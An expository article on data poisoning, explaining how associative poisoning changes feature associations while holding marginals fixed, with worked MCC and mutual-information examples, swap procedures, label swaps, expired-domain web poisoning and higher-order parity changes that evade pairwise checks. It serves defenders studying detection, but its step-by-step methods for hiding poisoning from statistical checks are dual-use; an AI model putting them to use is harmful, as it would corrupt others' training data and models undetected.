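# Detecting Data Poisoning with Marginal and Joint Feature Statistics

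## Poisoned training data and the statistics a defender can check

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting a machine-learning model's training data. A model learns whatever patterns its training data contain, so anyone who can change the data can change the model without direct access to it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known attack, on a program that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. It also lists later attacks on spam filters, malware classifiers, image recognition and language processing.

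A defender who knows what clean data look like can check for such tampering by comparing the number of records, how often each property occurs, how often two properties occur together, and so on for larger combinations. This does not require guessing the attacker's goal, but an attacker who knows which counts the defender will check can try to leave them unchanged. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) describe one such attack, associative poisoning, which creates or removes a link between two properties while keeping each as frequent as before. They claim it is very hard to detect. The difficulty depends on which counts the defender checks and what the defender can compare them with.

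### What the attacker can do

NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which the adversary inserts or modifies training samples, from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. In data poisoning, the attacker edits, replaces or adds records but has no control over training, which the victim carries out with their own procedure. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. Counts taken from a dataset can therefore help detect data poisoning but not model poisoning.

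*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes edits that change only the label, edits that change the input but keep the original label (clean-label attacks), and edits that change both. It counts wholly fabricated records in the last group. Attackers could also delete records, though Fendley and colleagues found that almost nobody has studied this. Replacing a record combines a deletion with an addition, so the number of records stays the same.

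Studies differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) takes the worst case, an adversary who has full knowledge of the data and the model and may either modify up to n records within set bounds or replace up to n records with arbitrary ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes someone who plants text on web pages without knowing which pages a crawler will collect. Mohus and colleagues place their attacker in between, as someone who knows the dataset and modifies it before the target gets it, but doesn't know the model's setup or the training process. Knowing the dataset matters for this attack because the attacker has to balance each gain with a loss to hold frequencies fixed, and can do that only roughly without seeing the data.

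Outsiders can poison some widely used training data. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that anyone could buy expired domains on such a list and serve new images from them. For 60 dollars, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which each contain hundreds of millions of captioned images. They also found that Wikipedia takes its snapshots in a predictable order, so a vandal can edit an article just before it is copied. They estimated that this could have poisoned 6.5% of the English edition's articles. Someone who buys expired domains cannot change the captions or add or remove addresses, so checking the number of entries in the list will not detect the attack.

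### Features, marginals and joint distributions

A feature is any measurable property of a record, such as a column of a table, an attribute of an image, the presence of a word, or the label. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a feature as a function that maps an input to 1 or 0, for example 1 if a picture contains cat ears. An example with ten invented patients and three such features will introduce the remaining terms.

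| Patient | Smoker | Cough | Fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The marginal of a feature is its distribution taken alone. Five patients in ten smoke, five cough and four have a fever, so the marginals are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 (for a yes-or-no feature the share of ones says everything). The joint distribution of two or more features gives the share of records with each combination of values. For smoking and coughing it looks like this, with the marginals standing, as the name suggests, in the margins:

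| | No cough | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Smoker | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The order of a statistic is the number of features it combines. The share of patients who smoke has order 1, the share who smoke and cough has order 2, and the share who smoke, cough and have a fever (patients 2 and 4, so 0.2) has order 3.

Two features are independent when every cell of their joint table equals the product of its two marginals, and associated otherwise. Smoking and fever are independent, since the product of their marginals is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and two patients in ten have both. Smoking and coughing are associated, since independence would require 0.25 in every cell and their table differs from that.

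Mohus and colleagues measure association in two ways. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, is the ordinary correlation of two binary features and runs from −1 to 1. Write P₁₁ for the share of records with both features, P₀₀ for the share with neither, P₁₀ and P₀₁ for the shares with only one of them, and p and q for the two marginals. Then

MCC = (P₀₀P₁₁ − P₁₀P₀₁) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

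For smoking and coughing, the numerator is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The denominator is the square root of 0.5⁴, which is 0.25, so the MCC is 0.6.

Mutual information, or MI, compares each cell with what independence would put there. It takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, weights it by the cell's own share, and adds up the four cells:

MI = Σ Pᵢⱼ ln(Pᵢⱼ / product of the cell's two marginals).

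The two cells of 0.4 contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.25) = 0.188 each, and the two cells of 0.1 contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.092 each. The sum is 0.193 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If every smoker coughed and nobody else did, the sum would be ln 2, about 0.693.

MI is zero when the features are independent and positive otherwise, so unlike the MCC, it doesn't distinguish features that tend to occur together from features that tend to occur apart. Mohus and colleagues prove that for two binary features, MI is zero exactly when the MCC is zero.

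The same association can look large on one scale and negligible on another. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labelled attributes, Mohus and colleagues give these shares for "high cheekbones" and "male": 0.26 neither, 0.29 male only, 0.32 high cheekbones only, 0.13 both. The formulas yield an MCC of −0.24 and an MI of 0.03. (Mohus and colleagues report an MCC of −0.25; the difference arises because the shares they give are rounded.) The MI looks negligible even though 31% of the men in the collection have the cheekbones label, against 55% of everyone else.

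### What the defender has to compare with

A defender needs some idea of what a count should be before calling it suspicious. That idea comes from a clean reference, which is trusted data or statistics of trusted data. Defenders differ widely in how much of a clean reference they have.

**The full clean dataset.** A defender who has every clean record can compare the suspect copy with the clean one line by line, or just train on the clean one. To detect changes, the defender needs only hashes of the clean files. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and there is no known way to alter the file without changing the string. In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and other partners tell curators to attach a hash to every piece of raw data, and users to check it at download and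 discard whatever fails. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined added such hashes after the team warned them. A hash check detects any edit, however carefully the attacker balances the frequencies.

A matching hash proves only that the data have not changed since someone computed the hash, so it cannot reveal poison added earlier. Hashing also flags harmless edits. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues tried to download the 3.3 million images of a 2018 dataset again. Of these, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often re-encode, crop and resize pictures, so a defender who discards every mismatch would lose 1.8 million images, most of them presumably harmless. Resizing a photograph seldom changes whether it shows a man, so most of these edits would barely change feature counts.

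**Summary statistics or a small trusted sample.** Often a defender can't get the clean dataset, but somebody has published its class counts, or a team has checked a few hundred records by hand. Hashes don't help here because the trusted records and the suspect ones are different records. The defender has to compare statistics instead, and the comparison is subject to sampling error. A frequency of one half, estimated from 100 random records, has a standard error of 0.05; with 10,000 records, the error falls to 0.005.

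Published defences differ widely in how much clean data they assume. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) list some detectors that use 100 verified clean examples and others that use 1,000. They also list De-Pois, which by default uses a fifth of the training data, or 10,000 images on the standard benchmark CIFAR-10. Reducing that share towards 0.5% lowers De-Pois's accuracy from roughly 0.9 to 0.7. The minimum needed in principle seems to be unknown. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) offers a test with a guaranteed detection rate, but leaves open both how little clean data would be enough and whether some attacks provably require any.

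Verified data are also expensive, and the verification may be wrong. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, Zeng and colleagues (2022) found that poisoning 1% of the trusted sample cut one detector's score (the area under its curve of hits against false alarms) by almost 40%. According to Han and colleagues, a single poisoned image among 100 pushed another detector below the random baseline. Human inspection is a poor safeguard. In the same line of research, 48 professional annotators looked at examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the image but kept the label. These detectors examine individual images. A frequency computed from 100 records changes by at most 0.01 when one of them is bad, so simple counts should suffer less from a little contamination.

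Anyone who trains on a general web crawl normally has no clean reference data. Carlini and colleagues point out that the web has no trusted snapshot and no curator to notice malicious edits. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also says there is no original version to hash, and advises organisations that cannot do the necessary checking to avoid such data for now.

Without a reference, the defender has to rely on assumptions. Khaddaj and colleagues show why, using backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in some training examples so that the same pattern later triggers a chosen output. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the trained classifier then tended to label any picture with an added hat as a cat. The poisoned pictures looked plausible and their labels were right. The untouched collection also contains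 patterns that work as triggers. For example, adding a tennis ball to another picture can make the classifier label it "tennis ball". A defender cannot tell the planted pattern from the natural one using the data alone. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence must assume something about the clean data or about the attack.

The same difficulty arises with even the simplest statistics. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen and colleagues (2017) considered counting labels as a defence, since their attack adds records that all carry one target label. They judged it ineffective because some labels were already far more common than others in the clean data. Label counts are the right order of statistic for detecting this attack, but the defender they considered had no clean counts to compare against, only the false assumption that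 labels should be roughly even. A defender with the clean counts could have allowed for the imbalance.

Statistical checks therefore matter to defenders who have partial or no knowledge of clean data. The claim that associative poisoning escapes detection concerns these defenders.

### The claim in four premises

Mohus and colleagues rank detectors in levels by how many features they check at once, and argue that the target of their attack will in practice use only detectors at the single-feature level. Their argument rests on four premises.

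1. The attack leaves every marginal unchanged. Mohus and colleagues derive this for binary features directly from the definition of the attack.
2. The defender checks nothing beyond marginals. They think it realistic that a target knows how often each feature occurs, and unrealistic that it knows joint probabilities.
3. Pairwise checks cost too much. In their view the time and memory required grow too fast with the number of features, all the more because the attacker may choose features that nobody has labelled.
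4. No clean pairwise statistics exist to compare with. They regard guaranteed clean datasets as unrealistic, though when they discuss defences they also suggest that a small trusted reference set could help.

The only premise that can be proved is that the marginals stay unchanged. The others concern what defenders know and what they have the resources to compute, which will differ between a hospital with forty columns of patient data and a company that crawls the web. The claim depends on every premise. If a marginal does shift, the simplest check may catch the attack, and if a defender can compute pair counts and has a record of them from clean data, there is no reason to check only marginals.

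## How a pair of features can change while each feature stays the same

The first premise, that associative poisoning leaves every marginal unchanged, follows from the arithmetic of a two-by-two table. The same arithmetic gives the limits of the attack, the number of records it needs, and its effect on the MCC and MI.

### One free number

The joint table of two yes-or-no features has four cells, which contain shares a, b, c and d of the records.

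| | Second absent | Second present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First absent | a | b | a + b |
| First present | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | 1 |

Suppose an attacker adds an amount ε to a and wants to keep every row and column total the same. The top row must still sum to a + b, so b must decrease by ε. The left column must still sum to a + c, so c must also decrease by ε. The bottom row must still sum to c + d, so d must increase by ε. Every change to the table that preserves the marginals therefore has the form (+ε, −ε, −ε, +ε), with ε positive or negative. Mohus and colleagues define associative poisoning as this change and call ε the poisoning extent.

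If both marginals match the clean data, a defender needs only one more number to check the pair, such as the share of records with both features. If that share also matches, so does the whole table, because the marginals and that share determine the other three entries.

No cell can fall below zero, so ε must lie between −min(a, d) and min(b, c). In a dataset of N records, ε changes in steps of 1/N, and each step requires changing two records. Smoking and fever are independent among the ten invented patients above. Suppose patient 1, a smoker without a fever, swaps fever values with patient 6, a non-smoker with a fever. There are still five smokers and four patients with a fever, but three smokers now have a fever instead of two. Here ε is 0.1, and the MCC of smoking and fever rises from 0 to 0.41. Patients 1 and 6 both cough, so the swap also leaves the number of patients with both a fever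 and a cough unchanged.

An attacker can't exchange values between two photographs as neatly, so Mohus and colleagues replace whole records. They replace εN records that have only the first feature with εN that have both, and εN records that have only the second with εN that have neither. The two-by-two table changes exactly as before, but each new record also brings its own values for every other feature.

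Those other features may not balance. Suppose a third feature occurs at rate r₀₀ among records with neither chosen feature, r₀₁ among those with only the second, r₁₀ among those with only the first, and r₁₁ among those with both. If the new records are typical of their cells, the overall frequency of the third feature shifts by

ε(r₀₀ − r₀₁ − r₁₀ + r₁₁).

The bracket is zero when the two chosen features have purely additive effects on the third. Otherwise, the third feature's marginal frequency changes. If the third feature's rate is 10% in three cells and 30% among records with both chosen features, an ε of 0.29 raises its overall frequency by almost six percentage points, which a simple frequency check would catch in any large dataset. The first premise is therefore certain for the two chosen features, but it holds for the rest only if the attacker edits single values or picks replacement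 records with some care.

### Effects on the MCC and on mutual information

The numerator of the MCC is ad − bc. After poisoning it becomes

(a + ε)(d + ε) − (b − ε)(c − ε) = ad − bc + ε(a + b + c + d) = ad − bc + ε,

since the four cells sum to 1. The denominator contains only marginals and doesn't change. With p and q for the two marginals, as before,

MCC after = MCC before + ε / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

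The MCC therefore changes linearly. Mohus and colleagues state this in their Theorem 1 for features that start out independent, but the same algebra applies to any starting table.

Setting the numerator to zero gives ε = bc − ad, the extent that makes the two features independent (the paper's Theorem 2). This value always lies within the limits, because bc can't exceed b or c and ad can't exceed a or d. An attacker with enough control over the data can therefore erase any association between two binary features without changing how often either feature occurs.

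Creating an association takes fewer edits when the features are rare. If two independent features each occur in half of the records, making them coincide perfectly requires an ε of 0.25, which means editing half of the dataset. With features that each occur in 1% of the records, the attacker needs an ε of only 0.0099 and edits just under 2% of the dataset. When the two features differ in frequency, they cannot coincide perfectly, so the MCC stays below 1.

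MI behaves differently. Its slope as ε grows is

ln[(a + ε)(d + ε) / ((b − ε)(c − ε))],

because the products of marginals inside the MI formula cancel. The fraction is below 1 while the features are negatively associated, exactly 1 at independence, and above 1 once they are positively associated. Raising ε therefore lowers MI until the features are independent and raises it from then on. A pair that starts independent is already at the lowest point, so its MI rises whether ε is positive or negative, which is the other half of Theorem 1. A pair that starts with a negative association has to lose it before it can gain a positive one, and MI falls to zero on the way.

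Near independence, MI is roughly half the square of the MCC, so an MCC of 0.1 corresponds to an MI of only about 0.005.

The CelebA pair from the previous section, "high cheekbones" and "male", starts out negatively associated, so it shows the whole course of the change. In every row of this table, 45% of the pictures have the cheekbones label and 42% have the male label.

| ε | Neither | Male only | High cheekbones only | Both | MCC | MI |
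|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.13 | −0.24 | 0.03 |
| 0.059 | 0.319 | 0.231 | 0.261 | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.118 | 0.378 | 0.172 | 0.202 | 0.248 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 0.29 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.57 |

In the last row, the attack reaches its limit because every man in the data has the high cheekbones label. Mohus and colleagues calculate that reaching this limit in their training set of 121,599 images requires replacing 35,085 pictures of men without high cheekbones and the same number of pictures of women with them. That is 70,170 pictures in all, or 58% of the data.

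Whether a pairwise check works can depend on which statistic it uses, as the third row shows. At an ε of 0.118, the association has reversed and the share of men with high cheekbones has risen from 31% to 59%, yet MI is back at its clean value of 0.03. A defender who stored only the clean MI of this pair would miss the change, but one who stored the MCC or the share of pictures with both labels would see it.

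An attacker who controls only part of the data can do the same on a smaller scale. Exchanges that keep the marginals of that part fixed also keep the marginals of the whole dataset fixed. An attacker who controls a random tenth of CelebA can reach an ε of at most about 0.029, which would move the MCC from −0.24 to −0.12. The largest possible shift grows in proportion to the share of records the attacker controls.

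### Features with many values

Many features, such as a patient's age and blood pressure or a photograph's average redness, are numbers rather than yes-or-no values. For these features, the attacker can swap one feature's values between two records.

Let record i hold the values Xᵢ and Yᵢ, and record j the values Xⱼ and Yⱼ. After Yᵢ and Yⱼ change places, the Y column contains the same numbers as before in a different order. Its mean, its variance and its whole histogram are therefore exactly what they were, and nobody has touched the X column. Only the pairing has changed. The covariance, which averages the product of each record's deviations from the two means, changes by

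(Xᵢ − Xⱼ)(Yⱼ − Yᵢ) / n,

where n is the number of records. If a 70-year-old with a blood pressure of 120 exchanges readings with a 30-year-old at 160, the covariance of age and blood pressure rises by 40 × 40 / n. For yes-or-no features the formula gives back the earlier result. The covariance of two such features is ad − bc, and one exchange between a record with only the first feature and a record with only the second raises it by 1/n, one step of ε.

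Pearson's correlation, the usual correlation coefficient, divides the covariance by the two standard deviations. Those don't change, so every exchange that raises the covariance also raises the correlation. Theorem 3 of Mohus and colleagues turns this into a procedure:

1. Sort the records by X.
2. Go through neighbouring records and exchange their Y values wherever the larger one comes first.
3. Repeat until Y is in ascending order as well.

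Each exchange raises the correlation, and the final arrangement has the highest correlation possible for those two lists of numbers. This maximum may be below 1, because two sorted lists are not always linearly related. Exchanging values until the lists are in opposite orders gives the lowest possible correlation.

For MI there is no such procedure. Proposition 3 of Mohus and colleagues says that no rule that looks only at the two records can guarantee that an exchange raises MI. Their argument uses the ratio between the actual density of records at a point and the density that independence would give there. They pick two narrow ranges of X and two of Y, which form four small rectangles, and move a little probability ε from the two off-diagonal rectangles to the two diagonal ones. MI then changes by approximately

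ε(ln r₀₀ + ln r₁₁ − ln r₀₁ − ln r₁₀),

where the r's now stand for the density ratios in the four rectangles. Those ratios depend on all the other records. Two datasets can contain the same pair of records and have different surroundings, so that the same exchange raises MI in one and lowers it in the other.

An exact example with binary features is to exchange the second feature's values between a record that has only the first feature and a record that has only the second. Among the ten patients, where smoking and fever start out independent, this raises MI from 0 to 0.09. In the CelebA table, the same exchange lowers MI because it weakens a negative association. The two records have the same feature values in both cases, so an attacker cannot tell from them alone whether MI will rise or fall.

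This result constrains attackers only a little. An attacker needs to see only the two records to strengthen a correlation. Raising MI requires some idea of the joint distribution, but an attacker who has the whole dataset can compute MI before and after the change.

Images are again harder than tables. To change the link between average colours, Mohus and colleagues look for the ideal exchange partner for each picture, substitute the closest picture from a held-out set, and keep the substitution only if both the correlation and MI improve. The new picture's colour is close to the ideal value but seldom equal to it, so the distributions stay only approximately the same.

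### Labels that change places

An attacker can also swap labels, since a label is a feature too. Zhao and colleagues call label-only edits "label flipping". If all the flips go one way, for instance from "spam" to "legitimate", the class counts change and a first-order check can find the attack. The counts stay the same if the attacker flips equal numbers in both directions.

*Resilience of Wireless Ad Hoc Federated Learning against Model Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes an attack of this kind on federated learning, where participants train models on their own data and then combine them. The attacker swaps the labels of two classes, such as the handwritten digits 4 and 9, and trains a model that classifies 4s as 9s. Another attack in the paper replaces every label 0 with other digits, which leaves a class empty, and anyone who counted the labels would notice. Swapping all the 4 and 9 labels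 is much harder to notice, though it also swaps the two label counts if the classes differ in size. To keep the counts exactly the same, the attacker has to relabel the same number of examples in each class.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 correctly labelled 4s and 1,000 correctly labelled 9s, and an attacker swaps the labels on 100 of each. Let the first feature be "the picture shows a 4" and the second "the label is 4". Before the attack, the two features always occur together, so their MCC is 1. After it, each label still occurs 1,000 times, but only 900 pictures of each digit have the right label, so ε is −0.05 and the MCC is 0.8.

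The pictures have not changed either, so the joint distribution of all their pixels is the same as before. (Learning theory calls this distribution the "marginal" of the inputs, a broader use of the word than the one here.) The poisoning changes only which labels go with which pictures, so a defender who studied the pictures or the labels alone would find no change in statistics of any order.

### The same exchange in statistics

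Statisticians have used this kind of change for decades, mostly to test hypotheses and to protect privacy. To judge whether two features are associated, they can ask how the observed table compares with other tables that have the same row and column totals. That requires a way of producing such tables. Diaconis and Sturmfels (1998), in *Algebraic Algorithms for Sampling from Conditional Distributions*, start from the observed table, pick two rows and two columns at random, and add this pattern or its opposite to the four counts where they cross:

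| | One column | Other column |
|---|---|---|
| One row | +1 | −1 |
| Other row | −1 | +1 |

Each step applies the change (+ε, −ε, −ε, +ε) to four counts in a table of any size. The procedure repeats such steps, discarding any that would make a count negative, and can reach every table with the given totals. So any change that preserves both marginals breaks down into a series of these small exchanges, even when the features have many categories.

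One example is a table of birth and death months for 82 descendants of Queen Victoria, which statisticians had used to test whether people tend to die near their birthdays. In a simulation of a million steps, which took about three minutes on a personal computer of the time, unrelated months produced a table at least as far from independence about 68% of the time. The data therefore did not support the idea.

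Another example is a table of 592 people sorted by four hair colours and four eye colours. Diaconis and Sturmfels report that exactly 1,225,914,276,276,768,514 different tables have the same totals for each hair colour and each eye colour. A defender who checks only these marginal totals cannot distinguish the true table from any of the others.

Twenty-five years later, *Markov bases* (2023) reviewed the research that followed and gave networks and relational data as typical uses. Data miners use a similar exchange on large yes-or-no tables, such as lists of shopping baskets. *Tell Me Something I Don't Know* (2020) describes a version that takes one record with feature x but not y and another with y but not x, then gives the first record y instead of x and the second x instead of y. This preserves the frequency of every feature and the number of features in each record. It does not change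 the association between x and y, but it can change the association of either with a third feature. An attacker could use it to pass checks on both record lengths and marginals.

Preti, De Francisci Morales and Riondato (2025), in *ALICE and the Caterpillar*, describe how analysts use shuffled datasets to test a pattern found in real data. The analyst produces many shuffled versions of the data and checks how often the pattern appears in them. If it rarely appears, the frequencies and record lengths alone don't explain it. Preti and colleagues restrict the exchanges further to preserve more of the original structure, and find that this changes which patterns count as significant. A defender could use the same test to list the associations in a suspect dataset that are too strong to be explained by chance. The list would include both planted and genuine associations, and the defender would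 need outside knowledge to tell them apart.

### Data swapping and the traces it leaves

The closest precedent comes from statistical offices, which must publish useful data about people without revealing anything about a particular person. Tore Dalenius and Steven Reiss proposed data swapping for this purpose in 1978 and published a fuller version in 1982. *Data Swapping* (Fienberg and McIntyre, 2005) describes how the office exchanges the values of sensitive variables between records while keeping the counts up to some chosen order the same. An intruder who finds a rare combination in the released data can't be sure that it belongs to a real person. Dalenius and Reiss called two databases "t-order equivalent" if all their counts up to order t agree. By that definition, a dataset after associative poisoning is first-order equivalent to the clean one.

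The US Census Bureau used a variant for its 1990 census. It exchanged records between census blocks, which are small areas, for people or households that matched on chosen variables. Tables that used only the block and those variables stayed exact. Other tables could change, and Fienberg and McIntyre relay a warning that the exchange may weaken the association between where people live and variables not used for matching. An associative poisoner would aim for this side effect, which the Bureau accepted to protect privacy.

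*A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* (2025) points out that swapping always preserves the distribution of each single variable, unlike the system the Census Bureau used for the 2020 census. It also notes that any rearrangement of a column is a series of two-record exchanges. Checking a column's distribution alone therefore can't detect that its values were shuffled, however thoroughly.

Given this history, Mohus and colleagues' phrase "a previously unrecognised threat" is too strong if it refers to the mechanism itself. Their new contributions are to use the mechanism deliberately against generative models and to report experiments in which trained image generators reproduce the altered associations.

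*Conditions for swappability of records in a microdata set* (Takemura and Hara, 2006), a paper on data privacy, gives the example of a 55-year-old male nurse in Tokyo and a 50-year-old female police officer in Osaka. If their records swap occupations, every single-variable count stays the same, but the joint counts of occupation with age, sex and residence all change. If the records swap both age and occupation, the joint count of age and occupation stays the same, but the joint counts of each with sex and residence change.

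An exchange between two records preserves the joint table of two features if the records agree on at least one of them, or if the exchange moves both features or neither. An attacker who wants to change only one pair therefore has to find records that differ on both target features and agree on everything else. Patients 1 and 6 were such a match, since they agreed on coughing. Exact matches are easy to find in a table with three columns, but a table with hundreds may have none. Exchanges between poorly matched records change other pairs too, particularly where a target feature is already associated with another feature. Among the ten patients, smokers tend to cough, so giving fevers to randomly chosen smokers would usually create an association between fever and coughing as well. A defender might then detect the attack in a pair that the attacker did not mean to change.

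Takemura and Hara also prove that no exchange between only two records can change a dataset while keeping all its pairwise tables the same. This becomes possible when more records exchange values. Fienberg and McIntyre give an example with seven records and three yes-or-no variables, X, Y and Z. Records 1 and 5 exchange their values of X, and so do records 4 and 7.

| Record | X, Y, Z before | X, Y, Z after |
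|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 7 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first exchange alone would change the joint table of X and Z, but the second reverses that change. Together, the exchanges leave all three pairwise tables unchanged but reduce the number of records with all three features from one to zero.

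## Changes that appear only among three or more features

Hidden changes like the one in Fienberg and McIntyre's example exist at every order, so a defender who checks every group of k features can still miss a change that appears only among k + 1. For example, checking every pair can miss a change that appears only among three features.

### Parity

Suppose features X and Y are the results of two fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A third feature, Z, is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. This rule, called exclusive or (XOR), gives every record an even number of ones. The table compares these three features with three independent coin tosses.

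| X, Y, Z | Three independent coins | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.125 | 0 |

In both columns, each feature occurs in half of the records, and any two features show each of their four combinations in a quarter of them. Every pair is therefore independent, with an MCC and an MI of zero. Yet under XOR, any two features determine the third. A defender would notice this only at order 3, because no record has all three features, while one in eight would if the features were independent.

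The example extends to any number of features. *Symmetric Bounded Indistinguishability* (Williamson, 2026) compares uniformly random n-bit strings that have an even number of ones with those that have an odd number. Any n − 1 of the bits have the same distribution in both cases, but anyone who sees all n bits can always tell the cases apart. Cryptographers use such pairs of distributions to share a secret. Each of n people holds one bit, the secret is whether the number of ones is even or odd, and n − 1 people who pool their bits learn nothing about it. Similarly, a defender who checks groups of at most n − 1 features cannot distinguish the two distributions.

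O'Donnell and Zhao (2018), in *On closeness to k-wise uniformity*, call a distribution k-wise uniform if any k of its binary features behave like k independent fair coins. If the features are written as +1 and −1, this means that the product of the values in any group of one to k features must average zero over all records. The number of records needed to test this can grow quickly with k. O'Donnell and Zhao trace the subject back to Rao, who built small collections with this property in 1947. Eight distinct records, out of the 128 possible with seven features, are enough to make those features pairwise independent, so a dataset can pass every pairwise check and still be very far from random.

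Error-correcting codes provide examples for every group size. According to *Approximate degree, secret sharing, and concentration phenomena* (2019), any binary linear code of distance k + 1 yields two distributions that agree on every k features but that some group of k + 1 features separates perfectly. A change that treats all features alike, rather than singling out particular groups as these examples do, can stay hidden in much larger groups. Williamson proves that if two such symmetric distributions agree on every group containing a tenth of the features, they are also nearly identical on groups containing nine tenths, with a difference that shrinks exponentially as the number of features grows.

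### Why parity is the only hidden change

For two binary features, the only change to the joint table that preserves both marginals is (+ε, −ε, −ε, +ε). Likewise, for k binary features, only one pattern of change preserves every table of k − 1 features.

Each subset of the k features has a share, which is the fraction of records that have every feature in the subset. The empty subset's share is 1. This gives 2ᵏ shares for 2ᵏ cells, and *A Practical Guide to Simulating Correlated Binary Outcomes* (2026) shows that the shares determine every cell. The tables of k − 1 features fix every share except that of the full set of k features. Since the shares depend linearly on the cells, fixing 2ᵏ − 1 of them lets the cells vary in only one direction.

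That direction is the parity pattern, which adds ε to every cell with an even number of ones and subtracts ε from every cell with an odd number. Summing each pair of cells that differ only in one feature gives the table of the other k − 1 features. Each pair contains one even and one odd cell, so the changes cancel. Any two distributions with the same (k − 1)-way tables therefore differ by a multiple of this pattern.

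When a dataset has more features than the defender checks together, many hidden changes are possible. *Neighborliness of Marginal Polytopes* (Kahle, 2008) describes all of them as combinations of parity patterns, one for each group of features that no checked table covers. With ten binary features, the pairwise tables fix 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of 1,024 numbers and leave 968 free.

Kahle also proves that a change hidden from every table below order g must increase the counts in at least 2^(g−1) cells and decrease them in at least as many others. An attacker must therefore alter at least two records to hide a change from the marginals, four to hide it from pairwise tables and eight to hide it from three-way tables. This explains why Takemura and Hara found that two records are too few to preserve all pairwise tables. The four-record minimum is too small to hinder an attacker in a reasonably large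 dataset.

Statisticians often need a full joint table but know only the pairwise correlations. In *Characterization of multi-way binary tables with uniform margins and fixed correlations*, Fontana, Perrone and Rapallo (2026) point out that standard methods then return just one of the many tables that match those correlations, often the one without higher-order interactions. A defender who uses such a method to rebuild a clean reference from pairwise statistics is therefore assuming the third-order values rather than measuring them.

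### Building the third-order change from the pairwise one

The parity pattern for three features results from applying the pairwise change to X and Y with +ε among the records where Z is 0 and −ε among those where Z is 1. These two shifts cancel in the joint table of X and Y. Neither shift affects how often X or Y occurs at a given value of Z, so the joint tables of X and Z and of Y and Z also stay the same. The share of records with all three features falls by ε.

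Suppose a dataset has 800 invented patients, with 100 in each combination of sex, treatment and recovery. An ε of 0.0625, which moves 50 patients per cell, gives this result:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Women, treated | 150 | 50 |
| Women, untreated | 50 | 150 |
| Men, treated | 50 | 150 |
| Men, untreated | 150 | 50 |

The recovery rate is still 50% among treated patients, untreated patients, women, and men, and every pairwise table is unchanged. But the MCC of treatment and recovery is now 0.5 among women and −0.5 among men, so anyone who used these data to decide whom to treat would treat women and not men. The attacker had to alter 200 of the 800 records.

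The strength of the effect again grows linearly with ε. *Parametric families on large binary spaces* (2010) gives a formula by Bahadur that writes any distribution of binary features as the product of its marginals times a correction made of correlations of each order. With marginals p, q and r, the parity pattern leaves the pairwise correlations alone and moves the three-way correlation by

ε / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)r(1 − r)),

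up to its sign. This is the formula for the MCC with one more feature in the denominator.

When features are rare, the change requires altering few records, as it did for pairs. Suppose a million records contain three independent features, X, Y and Z, each with a frequency of 1%. About 100 records have both X and Y, and one of those also has Z. The parity pattern, with its sign chosen to raise the triple count, can make Z present in all 100 by altering 396 records, or 0.04% of the data. Each feature still occurs 10,000 times, and each pair still occurs together 100 times. But the triple count rises from 1 to 100, which anyone who had counted that triple in clean data would easily notice.

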